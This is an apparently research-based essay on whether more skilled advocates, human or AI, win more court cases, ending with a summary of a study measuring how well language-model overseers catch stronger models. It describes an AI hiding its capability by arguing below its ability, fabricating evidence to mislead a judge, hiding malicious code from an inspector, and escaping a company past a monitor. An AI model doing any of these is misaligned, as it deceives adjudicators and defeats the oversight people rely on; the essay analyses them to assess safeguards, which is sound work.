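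Outcomes are harder to compare because many recent cases are still open, and the recent cases that have finished are the ones that ended quickly. Shah and Levy therefore used only cases filed at least 180 days before their data ended, and compared those that finished within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60 percent of these cases before generative AI and 63 percent afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent, clear losses fell from 19 to 13 percent, and clear wins stayed below 1 percent. This method treats old and new cases alike, but it leaves out most lawsuits, including nearly all that go far enough to test skill at trial.

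Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy overlook good news in their own data, that people without lawyers now lose less often and settle more often. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because a plaintiff whose case the judge dismisses usually gets nothing either. Losses and dismissals together fell only from about 79 to 76 percent.

A more serious problem is that the mix of cases may have changed. Suppose AI raised the settlement rate from 20 to 30 percent in lawsuits people would have filed anyway, but for every 100 of those it also brought in 80 weaker ones, of which only 14 percent settled. The overall rate would be 23 percent, which is what Shah and Levy found. Nearly flat results are therefore compatible with no benefit from AI, or with a substantial benefit hidden by weaker new cases. Shah and Levy report no detectable change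 in the quality of cases, but outcomes alone cannot show this if AI also affects how well people present their cases.

### Do complaints written with AI do worse?

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would at least need to know which people used AI. Shah and Levy randomly sampled 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share flagged rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in early 2026. But the sample mixes complaints by lawyers with complaints by people without them, and Shah and Levy did not link the flags to case outcomes.

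Georgetown Law calls such detectors unreliable because they can mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text and miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. It adds that the accuracy test Shah and Levy cite did not cover legal documents. However, the detector flagged almost no real complaints from the same courts before 2023, which largely resolves the concern about false alarms. Missed AI text remains a problem, but it would cause the figures to underestimate AI use.

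Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, did link the text of complaints to what happened to them. He collected 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers, all of them in civil rights or a broad category called "other statutory", and scored each on three features that researchers associate with AI writing:

- Sentences of more uniform length.
- More of the words that AI systems overuse.
- A more varied vocabulary.

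He ranked the complaints on each feature and flagged those whose average rank was above the 75th percentile. Some complaints written before ChatGPT also scored that high, so he measured the increase over that earlier rate. Among complaints written without a court's standard form, the increase was 13.9 percentage points.

The score is a proxy and cannot prove that a particular person used AI, but it behaves as a measure of AI use should. The share of flagged complaints rose almost in parallel with the number of ChatGPT users, and the three features began to occur together much more often than chance would predict. On standard forms, which leave less room for free writing, the flagged share rose by only 4.3 points.

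Flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. But among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the rest. About 48 percent of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39 percent of the others. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4 percent of the flagged ones and 8.4 percent of the others, but that difference means little because there were only three wins in the 47 flagged cases.

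Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons why more polished complaints might do worse. A federal complaint has to give specific facts that make the claim plausible, and AI may be better at adding citations than at drawing those facts out of the user. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weak cases, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may convince them that a weak case is strong. His data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

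They cannot fully establish the difference either, because the comparison includes only finished cases. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges this limit, but it probably affects the two groups unequally. AI-style complaints became more common each year, so the flagged cases are likely to be newer on average. Newer cases that have already finished disproportionately ended early, often by dismissal. Timing could therefore explain some or all of the gap. Comparing flagged and unflagged complaints filed in the same months, with the same time to finish, would help test this.

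### What the flat results leave open

It is also uncertain how much of the rise in lawsuits AI caused. Georgetown Law points to growing household debt and to federal agencies bringing fewer cases on the public's behalf in 2025. Debt fits the data poorly, because people who fall behind on debts usually end up as defendants, and the number of federal defendants without lawyers fell slightly. The agencies' cutbacks fit better, because the largest increase in lawsuits also came in 2025.

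Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, compared ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts. Any local change that affected both groups equally, such as a new way of recording cases, would cancel out. By 2025, self-representation had risen by 6.6 percentage points more in ordinary cases than among prisoners, or 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends. The comparison does not rule out a drop in cases brought by federal agencies as an explanation, because that would mainly affect people outside prison. Prisoners also represented themselves in about 90 percent of their cases to begin with, so their rate had little room to rise. AI probably contributed to the surge, but nobody has shown how much.

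The results also reflect the AI systems and users of the time. Shah and Levy's outcomes come from cases filed no later than mid-2025, and models have improved considerably since then. They still have trouble with long legal tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 evaluation in which the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks on a legal benchmark, though a model can get most of a task right and still fail it. About 79 percent of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared before in Cohen-Sasson's data, compared with 70 percent of other complaints. Someone new to court may not know which facts to give a chatbot or what to ask it after the other side files a motion. These studies measure what an inexperienced person achieves with AI, which could be much less than the same system would achieve if it ran the whole case.

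The AI studies also don't test the situation in which Sandefur's work suggests basic help matters most. Their subjects are mainly plaintiffs in federal court who had already managed to file a complaint. Hector was a defendant in state court, and learning from a chatbot where to send his answer might have helped him more than a better-written complaint helps a federal plaintiff. Federal judges must already read filings by people without lawyers generously, so good drafting may help less in federal court than elsewhere.

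Two explanations for the flat results therefore remain possible. Most of these plaintiffs may have lacked something other than drafting, which would fit Sandefur's finding about doctrine. Or AI may have improved many individual cases, while weaker new cases and opponents' own use of AI hid the gain. A trial that offered AI help by lottery, like the trials of legal aid, could distinguish between the two. A comparison of finished cases is not enough to show that AI drafting makes a case worse. It is even weaker evidence that judges can resist a very capable AI advocate, because the AI in these cases mostly helped inexperienced people write documents, and many of the lawsuits ended before anyone had argued about the evidence.

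## Among parties who have lawyers, how much more does a better lawyer win?

In the studies that compare the most similar cases, a better lawyer raises a client's chance of winning by roughly 2 to 14 percentage points. Comparisons between lawyers are better evidence about a superhuman adversary than comparisons with people who have no lawyer, which partly reflect basic mistakes like Hector's. A very capable AI system would often face people who already have competent lawyers, so it matters whether extra skill still changes outcomes near the top of the human range.

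### Former judges as lawyers in China

The most detailed evidence comes from China, where some judges leave the bench to practice law because it pays several times as much. In *The Law and Economics of Lawyers*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) identified 16,768 of these former judges by matching judges who disappeared from the court records with lawyers of the same uncommon name who appeared within six months. They used 144 million published judgments from 2014 to 2021 to compare the former judges' results with those of ordinary lawyers.

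To compare similar cases, the researchers chose two simple kinds of lawsuit, over unpaid loans and unpaid goods. They matched cases on the type of parties, the plaintiff's demands, the terms of the contract, the facts the judge found and the legal provisions the judge cited. Chinese courts usually charge court fees to the loser and divide them when each side wins in part, so they defined a party's win rate as the share of the fees that the other side had to pay.

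Clients of former judges had win rates 2.4 to 7.7 percentage points higher than similar clients of ordinary lawyers, an increase of 8 to 23 percent relative to the usual win rate. The 23 percent increase was for defendants in sales cases, who gained 3.8 points over a usual win rate of about 17 percent.

Former judges might still attract cases with strengths that are missing from the records. Liu and colleagues tested this by following clients who stayed with the same law firm, and found that their results improved after the firm hired a former judge. They also used the former judges' weekly workload, which affects who takes a new case but should be unrelated to its merits. That method gave gains of 3.1 to 9.8 points, and comparing lawsuits by the same client in the same court gave gains of 2.0 to 7.2 points. For research without a lottery, this is strong evidence that the lawyers themselves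 made a difference.

A former judge could win through knowledge or through friends on the bench. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues looked at cases outside the area where each lawyer had been a judge. The advantage there was almost as large as in the full sample, and it did not shrink with distance. It was larger for lawyers who practiced in the field they had once judged. Clients of the same lawyers gained about another 2 points in the lawyers' home area.

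The gains also depended heavily on how good a judge the lawyer had been. Courts tend to give their most valuable cases to their most capable judges, so the researchers classed former judges as high-ability if they had handled more of these cases than average.

| Client | Gain from any former judge | Lower-ability former judge | High-ability former judge | Extra gain in home area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
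| Plaintiff, loan case | 6.5 points | 2.1 | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| Plaintiff, sales case | 7.7 points | 4.3 | 14.2 | 2.4 |
| Defendant, loan case | 2.4 points | 0.8 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Defendant, sales case | 3.8 points | 1.7 | 7.6 | 2.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the home advantage comes from knowing the particular judge, because they found none when the lawyer appeared before a judge who had joined the court later. But in three of the four comparisons the standard error is about 4 to 6 points, so the data could easily miss an advantage of 2 points. The evidence that knowledge helps is better, but prestige may explain some of the effect. A judge in a distant province might take an argument more seriously because a former judge is making it.

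Several features of Chinese courts limit how far these figures apply elsewhere. Judges there investigate the facts themselves and decide without juries or binding precedents, which gives them a lot of discretion. Until 2021, China did not strictly enforce its rule against lawyers practicing in courts where they used to work. The lawsuits were also simple, and the comparison matched them on the facts that judges found, so it misses any influence the lawyers had on those findings. Liu and colleagues therefore expect strong lawyers to matter more in complex cases, which seems right, but they did not measure how much more.

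### Why one strong lawyer can make judgments worse

Liu and colleagues model whether better lawyers also help judges reach the right answer. In the simplest version of the model, favorable evidence exists for each side with probability *a*. An ordinary lawyer whose client has such evidence finds and presents it with probability *r*, and a powerful lawyer does so with a higher probability, *p*. The powerful lawyer also undermines the other side's presentation, which reduces the ordinary lawyer's probability to *r*(1 − *d*).

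If only one side presents favorable evidence, that side wins. If both do, neither wins, and if neither does, the judge in effect tosses a coin. The powerful lawyer's client therefore wins with probability

½(1 + *ap*)(1 − *ar*(1 − *d*)).

Personal connections add a little more when the lawyer knows the judge.

Liu and colleagues fitted a version of this model in which the plaintiff always has favorable evidence, since plaintiffs usually win these lawsuits. They estimated *r* at 0.71, *p* at 0.87 and *d* at 0.23. A powerful lawyer presents evidence more reliably and also lowers the opponent's chance of successfully presenting its own from 71 to 54 percent. As an illustration, if each side has an even chance of having favorable evidence and both have ordinary lawyers, each wins about 44 percent of the time and the rest are draws. If one side instead hires a powerful lawyer, it wins about 52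 percent of the time and the other side about 36.

In the same example, an even stronger lawyer who presented the client's own evidence perfectly (*p* = 1) would raise the 52 percent only to 55, while one who completely neutralized the opponent's evidence (*d* = 1) would raise it to 72. Most of the remaining advantage in this model therefore comes from stopping valid evidence from having an effect, which an adversarial safeguard is meant to prevent. The model also assumes that lawyers can present only evidence that really exists, a limit that would not apply to an adversary that could make a false case look true.

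The researchers then simulated how often judges would reach the result they would have reached with full information. Judges did so in 80.5 percent of cases with two ordinary lawyers, 90.7 percent with two powerful ones, and 79.3 percent with one of each. Removing the powerful lawyer's ability to undermine the other side raised the rate in these mixed cases to 84.7 percent, while removing personal connections had little effect.

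They also simulated a growing supply of powerful lawyers. Errors rose slightly at first, because most of the additional powerful lawyers faced ordinary ones. Once powerful lawyers made up more than about a quarter of the profession, they faced each other more often and errors fell.

All of these errors are simulated, since nobody knows which of the real parties should have won. Liu and colleagues did observe how much rulings varied among nearly identical cases. They varied most when only one side had a former judge and least when both sides did. This fits the model, but consistent rulings can still be wrong. The model also fits some of the data poorly. It predicts that a former judge adds 5.6 points for defendants in loan cases, more than twice the observed gain.

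The ten-point improvement with two powerful lawyers is large enough that it might remain in a better model. It is the most encouraging result here for safeguards that use matched opponents. The claim that one powerful lawyer is worse for accuracy than none is much less certain, because it depends on a difference of 1.2 points.

### Asylum lawyers and the judges who know them

The opponent in US asylum cases is always the federal government, so differences between applicants' lawyers are easier to see. *Leveling the Odds* (Miller, Keith and Holmes, 2015) studies a random sample of 1,234 lawyers who handled 197,704 of these cases between 1990 and 2010. It measures a lawyer's quality by the share of earlier cases the lawyer had won, both overall and before the judge hearing the current case.

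With other factors held equal, a lawyer who had won every previous case was 18 percentage points more likely to win the next one than a lawyer who had never won. When only cases before the same judge were counted, the difference was 64 points. Miller and colleagues call a lawyer poor if they had won 4 percent of their earlier cases before the judge, average if they had won 24 percent, and good if they had won 60 percent. Compared with applicants who represented themselves, those with a poor lawyer did worse, those with an average lawyer were about 9 points more likely to win, and those with a good lawyer were about 40 points more likely.

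A lawyer can harm a client's case. One immigration lawyer lost his license in 2011 for violations that included missing filing deadlines and giving clients false government receipts. Miller and colleagues also found that the busiest lawyers were 17 percentage points less likely to win a case than the least busy. Once they accounted for a lawyer's past success, the most experienced lawyers did 12 percentage points worse than the least experienced, perhaps because many of the newcomers were volunteers from other fields backed by an established organization.

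Miller and colleagues think the likely mechanism is the lawyer's reputation with the particular judge, a form of relational expertise. Immigration judges typically decide more than a thousand cases a year, often with little evidence beyond the applicant's account of events in a distant country. A lawyer the judge trusts can make that account more believable. The lawyer may also learn which arguments the judge tends to accept.

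Differences between judges could explain much of the 64 points more simply, though. Suppose one judge grants 70 percent of applications and another grants 20 percent, whoever the lawyer is. Every lawyer would then win about 70 percent of cases before the first judge and 20 percent before the second. Those records would predict future results very well, even though no lawyer had affected any result. Miller and colleagues adjust for each judge's sex and career background, but not for how often the judge grants asylum. Some of the lawyers they count as good may therefore be ordinary lawyers who appeared before generous judges, and some they count as poor may have appeared before harsh ones.

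Lawyers also choose their clients. The researchers checked whether asylum seekers with lawyers had stronger cases than those without, but this does not rule out the best lawyers picking the best cases. Lawyer quality very probably matters in asylum hearings, but having an average lawyer instead of a poor one, or a good one instead of an average one, is likely to help less than these estimates suggest.

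A good record before a judge was almost as valuable when the judge had 17 years of experience as when the judge had four. The same doubt applies to this result. If the record mostly reflects the judge's generosity, the judge's experience would make little difference to the record's value, even if expert judges are harder for a skilled advocate to persuade.

### Criminal defense and the Supreme Court

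Abrams and Yoon (2007) studied public defenders in Nevada whose cases were assigned at random, so the lawyers could not choose the easy ones. Nelson and Epstein (2022) report in *Human Capital in Court* that veterans in that study reduced the average sentence by almost 20 percent compared with novices. Random assignment doesn't show why veterans do better. They may have learned on the job, or weaker lawyers may have quit. Either way, a defendant is better off with the stronger lawyer. Liu and colleagues found a smaller difference in matched criminal cases in China, where clients of lawyers who had been judges received sentences about 6 percent shorter.

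Effort can matter as well as ability. Agan, Freedman and Owens (2021), cited by Liu and colleagues, found that the same American defense lawyers do worse in cases the court assigns to them than in cases where the client pays them. A gap between two groups of lawyers may therefore partly reflect how hard they work.

In their own study, Nelson and Epstein examined 1,080 US Supreme Court cases from the 1980 to 2017 terms in which the Solicitor General's office, which argues for the federal government, represented one side. The office's lawyers are consistently good, so Nelson and Epstein could compare how newcomers and experienced advocates did against similar opponents. They matched the two groups on factors such as law school, past clerkships at the Court and which side had asked for the review.

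Lawyers who had argued at least one earlier case before the Court were about 14 percentage points more likely to win than first-timers, and 11 points more likely to get any given justice's vote. Since the government's opponents won only 35 percent of these cases overall, 14 points is a large advantage. However, the result for cases won depends on the matching, because the difference was not statistically significant in the full data with statistical adjustments for the same factors. The result for votes held up in both analyses. Having clerked at the Court or worked at a Washington firm did not detectably improve the chance of winning, so connections may matter less there than in the Chinese courts.

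A study of many more cases, *The SCOTUS Tournament* (George, Yoon and Gulati, 2025), found a smaller advantage. It covers 7,077 cases and 4,599 private lawyers from 1970 to 2023, and concludes that experience gives a meaningful advantage but does not determine the outcome. Bloomberg Government's *Even Superstar Supreme Court Litigators Can't Win Them All* (2025) gives figures from a draft of the study. First-timers asking the Court to reverse a decision won 55.2 percent of the time against other first-timers and 51.8 percent against "superstars", who had argued more than ten cases, a difference of 3.4 percentage points.

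### Does the advantage level off?

Nelson and Epstein's results are evidence against the saturation that the 3.4 points seem to show. They repeated their analysis with stricter definitions of "experienced", requiring up to ten earlier arguments, and in the full data most of the estimates grew. If lawyers learned nearly everything from their first argument, the estimates should have shrunk, because the stricter definitions count lawyers with several arguments as inexperienced. The Chinese results do not show an early leveling off either, since high-ability former judges had a much bigger advantage than the others. But none of these studies measures skill in equal steps, so they cannot show whether each additional step adds less than the one before.

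Better lawyers might help their clients even if they won no larger a share of their trials than other lawyers. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that parties tend to settle one-sided disputes, which leaves mostly close cases for the courts. Suppose that a star lawyer adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning any dispute, and that only disputes with even odds go to trial. In a dispute that would have been even, the star's client now has a 70 percent chance of winning, so the other side settles on terms better for the client. A dispute that the client had only a 30 percent chance of winning becomes even and goes to trial. The star wins half of all trials, as an ordinary lawyer would, and the advantage shows up only in the settlements.

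Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, tested Priest and Klein's theory with an AI model that estimates the chance of reversal in each Supreme Court case before the decision. Observed win rates are a weaker test because a rate of 50 percent could also come from an equal mix of certain winners and certain losers. In the 2024 term, most of the estimates were a little above 50 percent and few cases were hopeless. This largely supports the theory, after allowing for the fact that the Court chooses its own cases.

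That choice could also hide skill if some experienced lawyers persuade the Court to hear weak cases that it would otherwise have refused, because those cases would lower the lawyers' win rates. Pilaar's *The Making of the Supreme Court Bar* reports that lawyers with at least five earlier arguments filed 5.8 percent of the petitions the Court accepted in its 1980 term and 55.5 percent by 2008.

Case selection can also make lawyers look better than they are. SCOTUSblog notes that elite advocates often take over cases that someone else argued in the lower courts, and some may prefer cases they expect to win. Lisa Blatt has won 88.9 percent of her Supreme Court cases, but only four of the 15 lawyers with the most arguments have won more than 60 percent. Yoon told Bloomberg Government that the data showed no sign that lawyers chose cases based on their chances of winning, although George thought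 some might.

The range of skill at the Supreme Court is also narrow. According to Pilaar, the share of lawyers arguing there who were first-timers fell from 76 percent in 1980 to 43 percent in 2007. A first-timer may also have a long career in other courts and experienced colleagues helping with the case. George compares the Court to elite tennis, where skilled players face comparable opponents. We can learn very little from their close matches about how they would do against somebody far better than any of them.

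The advantage of having a better lawyer may still truly level off. Nelson and Epstein found that the justices' ideology still predicted their votes after accounting for the lawyers' experience. A better lawyer cannot win the vote of a justice who has effectively decided before the argument. If few votes are open to persuasion, the advantage would level off even if lawyers could still improve their arguments.

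To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign cases to lawyers with a wide range of measured skill and record the terms of every settlement. Studies of public defenders come closest, because defendants who accept plea bargains are also sentenced, so sentence length can reflect skill at bargaining as well as at trial. But comparing novices with veterans covers only two levels of skill, both well within the human range.

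## Can the pattern seen among humans be extended beyond the human range?

Data from human courts cannot show how often an adversary far better than any lawyer would win. Any prediction about such an adversary assumes, explicitly or not, an outcome function, which is a formula that gives the chance of winning based on the parties' skill or effort and the merits of the case. Very different outcome functions fit the human evidence about equally well, but beyond the range of that evidence they predict anything from a 70 percent chance of winning to near certainty.

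### Effort, skill and merits

The most widely used outcome function comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who studied people competing for prizes such as political favors. If one side puts in effort *x* and the other *y*, the first side wins with probability

*x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*).

The odds of winning are then (*x*/*y*)^*m*, so economists call this the ratio form. If *m* is 1, a side that spends twice as much as its opponent wins two thirds of the time. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) describes *m* as a measure of noise. When *m* is close to zero, each side has a nearly even chance of winning whatever it spends, and when *m* is very large, the side that spends slightly more almost always wins.

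A lawsuit should also depend on who is in the right. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, therefore made success depend on the defendant's true degree of fault as well as on effort. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, give the formula for the plaintiff's chance of winning as

*F x*^*α* / (*F x*^*α* + (1 − *F*) *y*^*α*),

where *F* is the degree of fault, between 0 and 1, and *α* is the weight on effort. Hirshleifer and Osborne found that the justice of the results, meaning how closely the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's fault, turns on how decisive effort is relative to fault. A second exponent, *β*, makes it possible to vary the weight on the merits separately:

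odds = [*F* / (1 − *F*)]^*β* × (*x*/*y*)^*α*.

The version that Osório and Luppi give has *β* equal to 1.

In this formula, a plaintiff with a large enough advantage in effort can overcome weak merits, as long as effort has some weight and *F* is not exactly zero. Suppose the merits are 99 to 1 against the plaintiff and both weights are 1. With equal effort, the plaintiff wins 1 percent of the time. With 99 times the defendant's effort, the chances are even, and with 9,801 times, the plaintiff wins 99 percent of the time. Doubling the weight on the merits raises the effort needed for even chances from 99 to 9,801 times the defendant's.

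A strict standard of proof also makes it harder to win a weak case by outspending the other side. *Standards of Proof and Civil Litigation* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2019) adds a standard of proof to the ratio form. In one illustration, a plaintiff with a weak case who matches the defendant's spending wins 1.8 percent of the time under the ordinary civil standard. If returns to spending are constant, this plaintiff would need to spend about 55 times as much as the defendant for an even chance. At the value the paper uses for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the plaintiff would need to spend about 67,000 times as much. But the standard protects whichever side does not have to prove its case, so it would hinder an AI developer who had to prove that a system was safe and help one whose regulator had to prove it dangerous.

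Effort may also overwhelm the merits only at levels too high to matter in practice. The Housing Court trial, in which seven times as much lawyer time brought no measurable benefit, gives a rough sense of how high. If hours count as effort and landlords behaved the same way toward both groups of occupants, even the upper estimate of the benefit implies an *α* of only about 0.3. Raising the chance of keeping a home from 34 to 99 percent would then take about 40 million times as many hours. But finding an argument that no lawyer would have found, as an AI system might, is different from working longer hours, and nobody has a scale that measures both.

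Chess players do have a scale for skill. In the Elo system, a player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400)).

Ignoring draws, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. Each equal step in rating multiplies the odds by the same amount. This is the logistic curve, which Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed as an alternative to Tullock's formula for contests including lawsuits. In his version, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. Jia and colleagues point out that taking a logarithm turns one form into the other, so if every doubling of effort counts as one step of skill, Tullock's formula becomes an Elo formula. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest Success Functions*, derived both from general axioms about contests,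 which gives them a firmer basis than convenience but does not establish that the axioms hold in court when one side is vastly superior.

### Three curves through the same points

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of formula. Let *d* be the stronger side's advantage in skill over its opponent, with one unit equal to the largest gap that researchers have observed. Suppose equal opponents each win half the time, and an advantage of one unit raises the stronger side's chance to 65 percent. That 15-point gain is close to the largest gains in the better-controlled studies of lawyers. Three models fit these facts:

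- **Model A** is logistic, with odds of (13/7)^*d*.
- **Model B** assumes that the merits decide half of all cases, splitting them evenly between the two sides. In the other half, the stronger side's odds are 4^*d*.
- **Model C** gives the stronger side a chance of 0.70 − 0.20 × (1/4)^*d*.

| Skill advantage (*d*) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 57.7% | 58.3% | 60.0% |
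| 1 (largest observed) | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 77.5% | 72.1% | 68.8% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 70.0% |

At ten units, the weaker side wins about 1 in 500 cases under model A and 3 in 10 under model C. An adversarial safeguard that relied on the weaker side would be almost useless under model A and poor under model C.

The models differ slightly inside the observed range. Halfway along that range, at *d* = 0.5, distinguishing model A from model C would take about 3,500 cases, and distinguishing it from model B about 44,000. Liu and colleagues had millions of Chinese judgments, so the number of cases is not the main obstacle to choosing between the models.

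The larger obstacle is measuring skill. If lawyers whom researchers rate at 0.5 are really at 0.54, model A predicts the same result for them as model B does for lawyers at 0.5. If they are really at 0.65, model A's prediction matches model C's for 0.5. The court studies use much cruder measures, such as whether a lawyer used to be a judge or how many cases the lawyer has argued. Settlements also change which cases reach a decision, which could easily move win rates by more than the two or three points at stake.

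Even perfect measurement would leave the ceiling uncertain, because the example doesn't require it to be 70 percent. The formula 0.90 − 0.40 × (5/8)^*d* also gives 50 percent for equal opponents and 65 percent at one unit, but it rises to almost 90 percent at ten. A curve of this kind can pass through the same two points with any ceiling above 65 percent. More human cases would show the shape between zero and one more precisely, and a sharp bend there would be informative, but a gentle bend would put almost no limit on the curve's values outside that range.

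The usual statistical margins of error don't help with this and can mislead. Suppose a study puts the chance of winning at one unit between 62 and 68 percent. If the researchers assume model A, the range at ten units is 99.3 to 99.9 percent. This narrow range reflects only their uncertainty about how steep the curve is, assuming they have chosen the right kind of curve. If model C is true, the right answer is 70 percent, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

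### What would make each model true

Model A would be right if a better argument could always improve the chance of winning any case. Jia and colleagues describe how such a curve can arise when each side's performance is its effort plus some luck and the better performance wins. That is a reasonable description of chess, in which no player is "right" before the game starts. A court is supposed to favor the truth, but the same pattern may still occur there.

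*Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2007) derives the ratio form from a court that reasons by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence. The court starts with some odds that the defendant is guilty and multiplies them by a number that depends on how strong each side's evidence looks. The side with the truth gets stronger evidence for the same money, but the other side can make up the difference by spending more. The odds have no limit if evidence can look arbitrarily strong. Skaperdas and Vaidya accept that such a court can be misled, because it takes evidence at face value.

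Model B would be right if advocacy could not change the outcome of some cases. A signed contract and a bank record, or the judge's ideology, might settle a dispute however well anyone argues. Osório and Luppi note that a 1987 model by Plott similarly assumed that lawyers' efforts cannot influence part of the legal system.

The 75 percent in model B averages cases in which skill makes no difference with cases in which, at ten units, the stronger side wins practically every time. A system that could choose its disputes would choose the second kind, so it would win more than 75 percent of them. We also know the share of cases that advocacy cannot change only for human advocates, if at all. If a superior system could cast doubt on a bank record that no lawyer would think to challenge, that share would shrink, and model B's results would move toward model A's.

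Model C would be right if every case stayed uncertain however good the stronger side became. In a second version of their theory, Skaperdas and Vaidya assume that each side either finds one piece of favorable evidence or finds none. With a court that has no initial leaning and treats the two sides alike, the first side's chance of winning can take the form

½ + (*s*/2) × (*h*₁ − *h*₂),

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the chances that each side finds its evidence, and *s*, which is below 1, reflects how far an unopposed piece of evidence moves the court. Since a side cannot do better than always finding its evidence while its opponent never does, its chance of winning cannot exceed ½ + *s*/2. If *s* is 0.4, the ceiling is 70 percent, and if the difference between the two chances is 1 − (1/4)^*d*, the formula is exactly model C. Extra skill stops helping because there is nothing more to find. A system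 that could produce a second and third piece of evidence, or fabricate one, would not face this limit.

Osório and Luppi reach a ceiling in another way. They assume that part of each side's argument is weak and that the opponent can exploit it. In their main model, the plaintiff's chance is

[*ax* + (1 − *b*)*y*] / (*x* + *y*),

where *a* and *b* are the shares of the plaintiff's and defendant's arguments that are sound. However much effort the plaintiff puts in, the chance never exceeds *a*. This is plausible if more effort means more arguments of the same quality. But an advocate more capable than any lawyer might make better arguments, which would raise *a* itself. Osório and Luppi treat it as fixed in the main model, though they mention that it could rise with effort.

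Real-world evidence also casts doubt on the simple ratio form. In many countries, the loser pays the winner's legal costs. Under that rule, the ratio form with an *α* of 1 predicts that both sides would spend so much that no case would be worth taking to trial, yet trials happen. This counts against that formula, but it is weak evidence for a ceiling, because an *α* below one half also allows trials and still lets unlimited effort win every case. A ceiling could also come from the adjudicator, who may be unable to follow the better arguments.

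Models B and C give similar averages, but they differ in how much a party gains by trying again. Under model C, a system with a 70 percent chance at each hearing would win at least one of three independent hearings about 97 percent of the time. Under model B, trying again would not help in a case that the merits decide. Researchers could distinguish the models by having the same advocates argue the same case before many separate adjudicators. Under model B, nearly all the adjudicators would agree in any given case if one side were far superior, whereas under model C they would split about 70 to 30 in every case.

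All three models also assume that the opponent keeps trying. Hirshleifer shows that under the logistic form, the side with less to gain may do best to put in no effort. In his example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66, the second spends nothing, and the first wins about 93 percent of the time. The two sides in this example differ in stakes rather than skill, but an opponent who expects to be outclassed could make the same decision. If the human side stopped investigating, a superior system might win more often than predicted by a curve fitted to cases that both sides contested vigorously.

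### An adjudicator who discounts the stronger side

A fourth possibility is that the stronger side's advantage eventually shrinks. Skaperdas and Vaidya assume that the court considers only the evidence, not who produced it or how. But an adjudicator who knew that one side was far superior might reason that it could make a persuasive case for almost anything, and so conclude very little from the persuasiveness of its case.

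Suppose an ordinary lawyer can build a persuasive case for 80 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones. A persuasive case is then twice as likely when the claim is true, so it should raise an undecided judge's confidence in the claim from 50 to 67 percent. If a superior system can build one for 99 percent of true claims and 98 percent of false ones, its persuasive case should raise the judge's confidence only from 50 to 50.3 percent. As the system's skill rises, its influence over a judge who reasons this way can increase at first and then fall toward zero, and the system will usually lose if it also has the burden of proof.

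This would protect against deception, but it would also prevent the system from persuading the judge of true claims. The judge would have to rely on what could be checked without trusting the system's account.

The protection also requires the judge to know how capable the system is, which a system could hide by working through a human lawyer or by arguing less well than it can. Judges who do know might instead give its arguments extra weight, as may have happened with the former judges in China. None of the court studies tested whether adjudicators discount an advocate for being too good. Human lawyers differ so much less in ability that the effect might not appear among them at all.

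### A fitted curve for AI oversight

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) tries to measure an outcome function for AI systems directly. Up to 14 language models played four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent. Each model received one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The researchers compared these ratings with the models' general capability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, which rates chatbots by which answers people prefer.

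They expected skill at a game to have two plateaus. Below some level of general capability, a model cannot really play, so small improvements do not help. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows, then levels off. They first tested this on a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four and try to reach 21 first. A player who lands on 16 can always win, because the opponent can only reach a number from 17 to 20. The same is true of 11, 6 and 1. The models' ratings roughly followed the expected pattern and stopped improving once the models had found this strategy.

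The upper plateau limits how often a system can win. If its skill at a game stopped rising at 147 Elo points above its opponent's, it would win 70 percent of the time, even if its general capability kept increasing. But the size of that lead depends on the game, so a plateau in a counting game is weak evidence of where one would lie in legal argument.

The four main games produced different patterns. In debate, a model acting as the overseer judged three rounds of argument between two other models. In Mafia, five "villagers" had to find and vote out one secret enemy before it eliminated too many of them. In the code game, one model hid a malicious function in a program and another inspected it. In the wargame, a role-play, an AI system tried to escape from a company while a monitor tried to stop it.

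| Game | Overseer's skill as capability rose | Opponent's skill as capability rose | Predicted success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rose | Roughly flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rose faster | Rose | 13.5% |
| Hidden code | Rose slightly | Rose faster | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Rose | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

The last column comes from a calculation about nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The 400-point gap is the difference in general capability between the first overseer and the final system. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Three steps that each succeed 80 percent of the time all succeed only 51 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance of success.

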